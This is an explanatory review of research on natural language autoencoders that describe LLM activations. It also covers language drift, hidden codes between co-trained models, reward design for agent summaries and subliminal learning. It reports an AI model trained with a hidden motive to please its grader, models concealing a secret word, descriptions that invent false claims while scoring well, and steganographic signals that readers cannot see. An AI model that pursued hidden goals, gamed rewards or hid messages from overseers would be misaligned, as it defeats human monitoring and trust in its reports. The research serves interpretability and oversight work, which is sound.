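A neuron's activity is only one of the thousands of numbers that a model computes for a token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes a whole activation at once. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In this method, the input is an activation and the code is a passage of English.

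The system consists of two language models, both adapted from the target model, which is the one whose activations they describe. The verbalizer is the writer, and produces a description of an activation. The reconstructor is the reader, and its task is to rebuild the activation from the description. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers take the activation at one token from one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the model.
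2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in total.
3. The reconstructor reads only these passages and produces a list of numbers as long as the activation.
4. The squared error measures how far apart the two lists are. It is the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers.
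5. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error. The reconstructor learns directly from the true activation. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produces 0.8 and 0.6. The squared error is (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08. To put such errors on a common scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

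FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean activation gives an average error of 0.2 and the reconstructions give 0.08, the FVE is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. Guessing the mean uses no text, so the FVE is a kind of gain over a no-text baseline. The systems for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

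### Keeping the text readable

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer could describe every legal contract as a fruit salad, and the error would still be small if the reconstructor had learned to turn "fruit salad" into the activation for a contract. The two models train together, so a private convention like this could develop. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose.

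Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this mainly with initial training, called a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries of the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

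During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this starting point. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token move further from those it had after the initial training (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

Both measures help keep the English fluent, but neither checks whether a statement is true. The verbalizer begins by imitating Claude's summaries, which are guesses about what the target model was processing because Claude wrote them from the text without seeing the activations.

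### Anthropic's checks on the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested five kinds of case where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The descriptions included this information more often as training went on, though some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the Claude Opus 4.6 system improved from 83% to 86%. A model that read only the original text would probably have done well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they contain anything a reader couldn't get from the text.

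The researchers checked for hidden content by altering the descriptions and measuring the effect on reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering their points made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow with training. So most of the information was in the meaning of the sentences, not their exact wording. Reconstruction got much worse when the researchers removed contradictory claims or cut a description to two or three sentences. These changes remove information, so the worse reconstruction isn't clear evidence of a hidden code. But contradictory claims can't both be true, so some false claims may have been helping the reconstructor.

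Writing quality fell steadily during training, which did not reward it. False claims about the source text were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were true more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

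The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the relevant activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

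Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation. The added numbers encode the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the activation affects the choice, but the activation could represent an instruction or a tendency towards a certain output rather than a belief.

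They raise a similar objection to descriptions suggesting that a model knows it is being tested. Such descriptions appeared more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to make the descriptions less common. This suggests that the activations contain something related to testing, but the pattern would be the same if they only reflected how artificial the prompts looked.

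### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored the descriptions on a second downstream task. They had an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The Haiku model did whatever it believed the automated grader used in training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor succeeded if it identified the motive behind these odd behaviours.

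Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors who had the descriptions, but not the training data that had created the motive, won 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the descriptions won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's activations.

This score is better evidence of useful content than the FVE, because the reader had to find an answer the researchers already knew. But the auditors still failed more than 85% of the time, and the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

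The verbalizer for this test started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned from the planted documents. Its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation.

An auditor can also benefit from descriptions that are mostly false, because one good lead may be enough and the auditor can check it. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

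This may help explain why the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help predict the effects of edits. Precise predictions need precise and correct claims, while a vague lead is useful in an open-ended investigation.

### Starting from false descriptions

The initial summaries may be only guesses, so another group tested what happens when they are bad, using Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one system normally and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

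The group then took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge how many of each system's claims were true of the text. They called such claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without accurately describing what the model was computing.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's descriptions, after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
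| Plausible claims after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended with almost the same FVE, although the normal one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the false-start system very slightly more truthful, but it cut the normal system's share of plausible claims by nearly two thirds. An auditor who saw only the FVE would have had almost no reason to prefer either system.

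Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction. In another run, every initial description ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. This statement disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. The false claims in the main experiment could survive because they varied from text to text.

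The group proposed two explanations for the false-start system's high score. One is that a few true details are enough to score well. Even when Claude was told to lie, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The activation comes from that last token, so the word may provide much of the information needed to reconstruct it.

Much of a normal description may be unnecessary for reconstruction. *Some observations about NLA explanations* tested Anthropic's released system for Gemma 3 12B, whose descriptions usually have three paragraphs, the last of them about the final token. Removing the first two paragraphs did little harm to reconstruction, but removing the last did much more. The group working on Qwen2.5-7B also trained a system using only the last paragraph of each initial description, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small penalty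 for length shortened the descriptions by about 40% and lowered the FVE by only 0.015, though some of the shortening came from terser wording.

The other explanation is that false claims can still carry information if they vary systematically with the text. If the verbalizer always describes texts about dogs as being about cats, the reconstructor can learn that "cats" means dogs. A paraphrase test wouldn't detect this, because a reworded claim about cats would still be about cats. The group compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

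The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. One could test this by giving the false-start system's descriptions to the normal system's reconstructor. Reconstruction should remain fairly good if it depends mostly on the correctly quoted last word, but get much worse if the two models have learned a convention of their own.

These results come from one small model, and the group used 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. Even their normal system's claims were true much less often than those of Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6. By their account, the text supported 64% of the Opus system's claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Descriptions from a larger model may therefore be true more often. But the Opus system had a lower FVE (0.61) than the small one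 (0.70), which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

### Whether the score can catch one false claim

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests this distinction on a released system for Qwen2.5-7B. In the test, the reconstructor receives two descriptions, and the one that produces the closer match to the real activation wins.

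The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from different conversations. In a harder test, another model changed a single claim in the correct description, for instance by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original then won only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing.

The size of the errors shows why. Denamganaï measured them as the angle between the real and the rebuilt activation. Changing one claim increased the angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording the description without changing any claims increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore gave a worse score to a reworded description with the same claims than to one that kept nearly the original wording but included a false claim.

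The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If the verbalizer had invented the original detail, both claims being compared were false, and there was no reason for the original to score higher. These systems invent details often enough that this could explain a good part of the result.

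In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a released system for the same Qwen model and changed 1,517 specific claims in them, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made reconstruction noticeably worse. That figure is a lower bound, because the method often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to reconstruction, but hiding their content words made it much worse, so the score seems to have depended mostly on the general topic.

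Dingeto also trained small systems on artificial stories and marketplace listings whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording far less but still used the true claims, so the false wording was a convention between the two models that had trained together. This is direct evidence that the second explanation for the false-start result is possible, although the systems were tiny and the texts came from fixed templates. The released Qwen system seems to fit the first explanation better, because so few of its specific claims affected reconstruction.

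### Other ways to read and check an activation

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a version of the method that Chalnev developed independently and trained on Qwen3-8B. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but often got details wrong. In one case, Alice gave away apples in the text, but Sarah gave away marbles in the description.

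Chalnev then compared the descriptions with probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. A language model using the descriptions classified texts as positive or negative with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a probe on the same activations. For multiplications with two-digit answers, the descriptions contained the correct first digit in 52% of cases, while a probe identified it every time. The activations therefore contained information that the verbalizer's descriptions omitted.

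A verbalizer could also make the opposite error by recognising the start of a calculation, finishing it, and reporting an answer that the target model had not yet computed. The description would then misrepresent the activation even though the answer was correct.

Unlike a probe, a verbalizer can describe something that nobody decided in advance to look for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, for example, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word and had a verbalizer describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. The descriptions recovered the word for most of the models.

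Training could also reward the verbalizer directly for true statements. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that adding a fact-checking reward made the names in descriptions more accurate while preserving the information used for reconstruction. The experiment covered one model, and the reward checked only for exact matches with the source text. This reward can therefore discourage invented names, but it cannot check claims about what the model believes or intends, because the source text doesn't contain the answer.

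## What happens when a model is trained to help its reader

Most of the scores described so far compare existing texts, but a developer can also use such a score as a reward. The writer produces several texts, the reader attempts the task with each one, and training makes the writer more likely to produce texts like those that scored above average. Over thousands of rounds, this becomes a search for any text that moves the reader towards the right answer.

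A score that works well for comparing ordinary texts can be a poor guide for training. Suppose someone ranks ten existing summaries of a report by how well a reader answers multiple-choice questions from them. All ten are normal prose, so the top one probably covers the report best. Now suppose a model is trained to write summaries that get a high score. If it writes a phrase that nudges the reader towards option C, and C is often the right answer, the summary scores well and training makes the phrase more common. Training uses only the score, so it treats this summary the same as one that scored well because it was clearer.

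### Agents whose English drifted

Researchers saw this happen with small models well before today's language models. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) set up a translation game in which one model, the writer, translated a French sentence into English, and another, the reader, translated that English into German. Both models could already translate before they were trained together. The writer's reward was the log probability that the reader gave to the correct German sentence, and it did not depend on whether the English was good.

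The table shows BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reader only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for matching an image | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
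| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both models improved the German by about 8 points, but the English score fell by more than half. When a model's text moves away from a language's ordinary grammar and meaning, this is called language drift. Most of the improvement in German did not depend on drift, since training the reader alone gave 6 of the 8 points. A recent example of drift is the garbled text in some early runs of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

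The reward for probable English came from a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. This reward encourages grammatical messages but does not check their meaning. In the paper's example, a writer that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" might send "democracy is a political system", which is good English. The other extra reward was for meaning, which a separate model could check by comparing the English message with the photograph that the French sentence described.

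With both extra rewards, the English recovered most of what it had lost, and the German was better than without them. So in this game, letting the English drift led to a worse solution than constraining it. When the language model was trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia, the English score reached 26.24, almost back to where it started.

Lee and colleagues also had to limit message length. Without a limit, the writer tended to repeat the same token because it had no incentive to stop.

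Other researchers changed the training procedure. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copied the model, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then had the original imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved task performance without any outside check on the language. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, trained a writer, which gives instructions, and a reader, which carries them out, on many tasks at once. They proved that this eliminates drift in a well-studied family of signalling games and found that it reduces drift in a complex strategy game, possibly because a private meaning that suits one task is unlikely to suit them all.

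Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, prevented the writer from inventing new language. In their game, the writer describes one of two pictures and the reader has to pick the right one. A frozen captioning model proposes 20 captions for the picture, and training affects only which caption the writer chooses. In tests with people, writers trained this way communicated better than writers trained with the other methods in the paper.

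A writer that chooses from fixed captions always sends a fluent message, but its choice can still act as a code. A writer and reader that learned together could agree that any caption starting with "Jenny" means the darker picture. The reader needs only one bit to pick between two pictures, and a choice among 20 captions can convey up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, regardless of what the captions mean.

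### A hidden signal in a map

Drifted English usually looks wrong. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, described a case where the intermediate product looked normal. CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of picture into another, and this version learned from about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Training tries to make the networks reverse each other by reducing the error

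‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope was that the map's visible features would carry the information G needed to rebuild the photograph. But a map omits most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of each roof, and the error counts those details too. F learned to store details of the photograph in the map as a fine, nearly invisible pattern, and G learned to use the pattern.

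Nobody had rewarded the networks for hiding anything. The map had to look like a map but carry more detail than a map normally shows, and a faint pattern met both requirements. A similar conflict arises when a summary has to be short and read normally but is also rewarded for including details that a short summary would leave out.

### Rewarding a summary when the task succeeds

The main current use of this kind of training is for agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands, searching or editing files. Every action and result goes into the agent's context, the text the model can read at one time, and a long task can fill it. When it does, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier history and the agent continues from the summary.

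In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first tested how much summaries affect an agent's performance. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent solved 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own, and 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

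This is an ordinary extrinsic evaluation with a fixed reader, and the 6.5-point range amounts to 13 tasks out of 200. The agent did better with another model's summaries than with its own, which suggests that a summary's quality can matter more than its familiarity to the reader. He and colleagues similarly found that readers had no advantage with summaries from their own model family.

CompactionRL trains one model both to carry out a task and to summarize its own context. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary, then continues from that summary and a verbatim copy of the two most recent steps. If the model completes the task, both its actions and its summaries receive the reward. Li and colleagues added no separate reward for summary quality, because a hand-designed measure might miss details the model needs later.

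One reward at the end of a long task makes it hard to tell which summary helped. A second model therefore estimates how well the task is going at each point, so that training can reinforce text that led to a better result than expected. The credit for each token is

Â = (γλ)^N × A

where A is the estimate calculated within one stretch of work between compactions, N is the number of tokens the model wrote after that stretch, and γλ is a number no greater than 1. Earlier stretches therefore get less credit for the final result. Removing this correction lowered the larger model's score on SWE-bench from 66.4% to 63.0%.

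To isolate the effect of training the summaries, the researchers also trained a version that used compaction but learned only from its actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on SWE-bench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. All versions used compaction during testing.

| Model and training | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, no further training | 50.5 | 13.5 |
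| Actions only | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| Actions and summaries | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no further training | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Actions only | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Actions and summaries | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, training the summaries added less than two points, about as much as some of these scores varied between test runs. The evidence is stronger on Terminal-Bench, where training added 7.8 and 4.5 points.

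The summaries also grew longer and more detailed during training, while those from the version trained only on its actions became shorter. A model judge scored summaries from 79 tasks for accuracy and usefulness on a scale of 0 to 5. CompactionRL averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for a model trained without compaction (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.02 to 0.42). The weaker summaries had ordinary faults, such as reporting an old test failure as current or calling an unfinished task complete. This reward therefore seems to have made the summaries slightly more accurate, although it did not measure accuracy.

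Rewarding a model for summarizing, whatever the result, risks rewarding empty summaries. In *ReSum*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause and summarize while solving mathematics problems. They compared attempts that continued from the same point with and without a phrase such as "In summary", which is a sensible way to measure what summarizing contributes. But they also gave a bonus of up to 0.2 for summarizing spontaneously, even when the answer was wrong. They detected summaries by searching for keywords, so a model could earn the bonus by writing the phrase and summarizing nothing. Average accuracy still rose by about four points over a standard method, so this did not ruin the results.

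### Rewards for prediction and for dependence on the history

A writer that is rewarded only at the end of a task gets very little feedback. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) adds two rewards that score every update of a running summary. In one experiment, the writer reads a scientific paper in pieces of about 500 tokens and, after each piece, rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens. A frozen reader then answers five multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. In the other experiment, the writer keeps a description of what a simulated user wants, and a frozen assistant uses it to continue the conversation.

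Both rewards come from a scoring model, q, trained beforehand on good, vague and partly invented summaries. The prediction reward measures how much the summary helps q predict a target, such as the answers to the five questions:

prediction reward = average over the target's tokens of [log q(token | summary) − log q(token | no summary)]

This score estimates the usable information in a single summary, with q standing in for the best reader. Its correlation with how well the reader later answered the questions was 0.32. Without subtracting the no-summary baseline, the correlation was only 0.05, because the score mostly reflected how hard each paper's questions were.

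The history reward measures how much the summary depends on what the writer has actually seen, which is its previous summary and the new piece of text:

history reward = average over the summary's tokens of [log q(token | history) − log q(token | no history)]

Suppose the summary contains the word "mice", which has a probability of 0.4 given the history and 0.05 without it. Its score is log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.05) = 3 bits. An invented word with a probability of 0.05 in both cases scores 0 bits and lowers the average.

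Jeong and colleagues rejected the alternative of rewarding the summary for helping a model reconstruct the history, because an invented sentence placed after several true ones need not make reconstruction any worse. The false claims that remained in the descriptions of activations show the same weakness.

### Why predicting the target is not enough

The argument for the history reward is that many different summaries will predict the answers equally well, because the answers contain so little information. Five questions with four options each have at most 5 × log₂ 4 = 10 bits of answers. If the writer's vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, a 500-token summary could in principle carry about 8,300 bits.

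Divide a summary into the part that helps to predict the target, z_Y, and padding, z_noise, that the writer made up without using the history. Then

H(Y | z_Y, z_noise) = H(Y | z_Y)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the target Y. The padding leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the prediction reward does not penalise it. The writer is also a language model that tends to produce fluent, likely text, so the padding will probably sound plausible.

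This shows only that the prediction reward does not penalise invented claims. The reward can also be higher for invented claims that lead the reader to the right answer. Suppose a paper reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice, and a question asks whether the drug worked. A summary that says patients lived longer is false, but it leads the reader to answer correctly. The writer still needs some true information from the paper to know which answer the invented claim should support.

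The table shows the results for different combinations of rewards. The score for scientific papers is a percentage of the maximum, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −⅓ for a wrong answer. Satisfaction is a model judge's rating out of 10, compared with the same assistant without a summary.

| Rewards | Score on papers | Contradicted claims, papers (%) | Contradicted claims, conversations (%) | Change in satisfaction |
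|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.30 | 0.50 | 11.04 | −0.09 |
| Task | 54.44 | 0.65 | 7.04 | −0.30 |
| Task and prediction | 51.54 | 0.56 | 6.48 | −0.18 |
| Prediction and history | 50.30 | 0.78 | 10.53 | 0.00 |
| All three | 66.39 | 1.06 | 4.27 | +0.05 |

The results on conversations partly support the argument. Dropping the history reward from the full method raised the share of contradicted claims from 4.27% to 6.48%. But adding the prediction reward to the task reward did not make the writer invent more, and the history reward did little to reduce false claims without the task reward. On scientific papers, the full method had the most contradicted claims of any row in the table, although all the figures were low. Conversations may give the writer more opportunity to invent, because a user's wishes often have to be inferred while a paper states its facts explicitly.

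The full method's lead on papers also depended on when the prediction and history rewards ended. Jeong and colleagues phased them out about halfway through training, leaving only the task reward. Keeping them on throughout gave a score of 57.10, less than three points higher than using the task reward alone.

In the conversations, training on the task reward alone raised the reward but made the descriptions less useful to the assistant. The reward was a rating of how accurately the final description captured the user. It rose from 8.32 to 8.79, close to the full method's 9.00, yet the assistant did worse with these descriptions than with none. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the reward covering only the final description, while the assistant had been relying on the earlier ones, including their errors.

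The history reward, which is designed to keep summaries accurate, can also cause language drift that makes them harder to read. The reward is a difference between two probabilities, so the writer can raise it by producing text that would be very unlikely without the history, such as clipped, note-like strings. Without the task reward, the writer eventually drifted towards what Jeong and colleagues call "telegraphic strings".

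### Rewarding a summary for restoring what is missing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a summarizer without giving it any task. The writer is a small model with 2 billion parameters, and its training data are about 5,000 histories of agents searching the web or writing software. Training has four steps:

1. The writer summarizes the older part of a history.
2. A program splits that part into blocks of roughly 512 tokens and removes half of them at random.
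3. A frozen reader with 9 billion parameters receives the summary and everything that remains, and tries to write out the missing blocks.
4. A judge model compares each reconstructed block with the original. Recall is the share of the original that the reader recovered, and precision is the share of the reader's text that the original supports.

The reward is

average of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

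Suppose two blocks are missing. The reader's recall and precision are 0.7 and 0.9 on the first block, and 0.5 and 0.7 on the second, so the average sum is (1.6 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 1.4. If the summary uses 600 of the 1,000 tokens allowed, the penalty is 0.06 and the reward is 1.34.

The reader could predict some of the missing text without a summary, and the formula does not subtract this. But training compares eight summaries of the same history with one another, so the predictable text should raise all eight scores about equally and have little effect.

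For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with the same data and length penalty, but used a judge's direct rating of each summary as the reward. The table shows results on web search (DeepSearchQA), software problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about long conversation histories (LongMemEval-S).

| Summaries | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
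| No training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Judge's rating as reward | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction as reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Full history, no summary | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Reconstruction was the better reward on all three. This may be partly because an overall rating can go up when a summary merely looks thorough, while reconstruction tests whether the summary contains particular content. On the two agent tasks, the summaries scored within 0.04 of the full history at about a quarter of the cost. On LongMemEval-S they scored far below it, so they still lost a lot of detail that someone might ask about later.

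### Whether the summaries work for other readers

A summarizer trained with one reader might learn wording that helps only that reader. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving SumOne's summaries to agents built on four models from other developers: Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In all eight comparisons, the agents scored higher with SumOne's summaries than with their own, by 3 to 8 points on SWE-bench and 5 to 7 on DeepSearchQA. The DeepSeek results are slightly less independent because the same model served as the judge during training.

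Changing the software that runs the agent gave less consistent results. Across four such programs running the same model, SumOne's lead over the agent's own summaries was 7, 4, 1 and 0 points.

Given these results, most of the benefit is unlikely to come from a private code between the writer and its training reader. But no people took part in the tests, so the results do not show whether people would find the summaries easy to use. All the readers were language models, which learn from similar text and can cope with dense lists of file names, abbreviations and error codes. A style that suits all of them might still be slow or confusing for a person to read.

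### Design choices

The systems differ in several choices that affect what kind of text the search can find.

| System | Reader during training | Limit on length | Penalty for unusual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation game | Trains with the writer | No longer than the French sentence | Optional reward for probable English |
| CompactionRL | Same model as the writer | Maximum response length only | None |
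| MaxIM | Frozen | 500 tokens for papers, 1,024 for conversations | Yes |
| SumOne | Frozen | A maximum, plus a cost for each token | None |

A reader that trains with the writer can learn a new code, as happened in the translation game and CycleGAN. Lazaridou and colleagues expected less drift with a frozen reader because it can't learn one. But the writer can still learn to exploit a frozen reader's quirks. Chu and colleagues relate CycleGAN's hidden pattern to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to give a particular output. Such changes can work on a network that has stopped learning. Prover-verifier training instead keeps retraining the reader to recognise wrong solutions.

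CompactionRL is a special case because the same model writes and reads the summaries, and both abilities change together. The model could therefore develop a private convention that other models don't understand. A simple way to check would be to give its summaries to a different model. Li and colleagues gave other models' summaries to an untrained agent, but they didn't give the trained model's summaries to other agents.

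None of the three summarization systems was trained with several different readers. Training with several should reduce what a system gains by exploiting one reader's quirks, since a summary would have to work for all of them. It would protect less against quirks that the readers share, which may be common among models trained on similar data.

A length limit stops the writer from copying out the whole history, but it also favours shorthand. In SumOne, a weak length penalty gave needlessly long summaries and a strong one removed useful information. Neither result shows how readable the summaries were.

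Penalizing unusual text, as Anthropic did when training its verbalizer, keeps text fluent, but fluent text can still be unrelated to its subject, as the sentence about democracy shows. CompactionRL and SumOne used no such penalty, and neither paper reports garbled summaries. Their training, at 100 to 600 steps, may have been too short for much drift, and both started from models that already wrote fluently. But hidden content might not make a summary look odd, and none of the three studies reworded its summaries to check whether the reader depended on the exact phrasing.

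## Telling plain meaning from hidden or model-specific signals

When a text helps a model much more than it helps a person, it may contain a hidden signal, or the person may find it hard to read. Only one of the four common explanations involves a code.

The downstream model may know more or reason better than a human reader. Suppose a patient's notes list simvastatin and a new prescription for a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. A model that knows pharmacology can infer a risk of muscle damage, as could a pharmacist, though most people could not. Everything the model needs from the notes is in their ordinary meaning.

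An intermediate output may use notation that is unfamiliar but learnable. A chess player can set up a board from "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and anyone else could learn to in an afternoon. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a compressed notation for models that mixes languages, symbols and abbreviations. In small informal tests, models could answer questions from it, although people often found it hard to read.

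Related models may share accidental patterns. A model instructed to love owls might write certain numbers slightly more often, and a model built from the same base might pick up the preference for owls by training on those numbers. A person or an unrelated model would not detect that preference in the numbers.

The writer and reader may also share a deliberate code. For example, a summary that opens with a date might mean "yes". A code doesn't need a human designer. The CycleGAN networks developed one because it reduced their training error. In a code, unlike an accidental pattern, the writer produces the signal because the reader can use it. A code may also be obvious. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models learn to hide messages more easily than they learn to reason inside innocent-looking text.

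### A trait passed on through numbers

The best-known example of an accidental pattern is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. One model, the teacher, receives an instruction that gives it a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random-looking numbers.
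3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. A second copy of the same base model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, but the result depends heavily on how the student is trained. With a cat-loving teacher, one of Feng and colleagues' student models named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time with the most restrictive setting of LoRA, a method that limits those changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA itself caused the effect. But Feng and colleagues found that other ways of restricting training also strengthened the effect, so LoRA is probably not the whole explanation.

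The effect is also easy to miss. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping the model's default instructions in place. The student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same instructions, but 12.9% of the time without them, not far above the 8.9% before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tests how much the teacher and student need to have in common, using small models whose starting weights and training data are public. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

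| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but transfer is far weaker without one. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is smaller still. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students and looked for unusually strong results, which may be why they detected an effect that the smaller test did not. Some models may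 not show the effect at all. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially none in a Ministral model.

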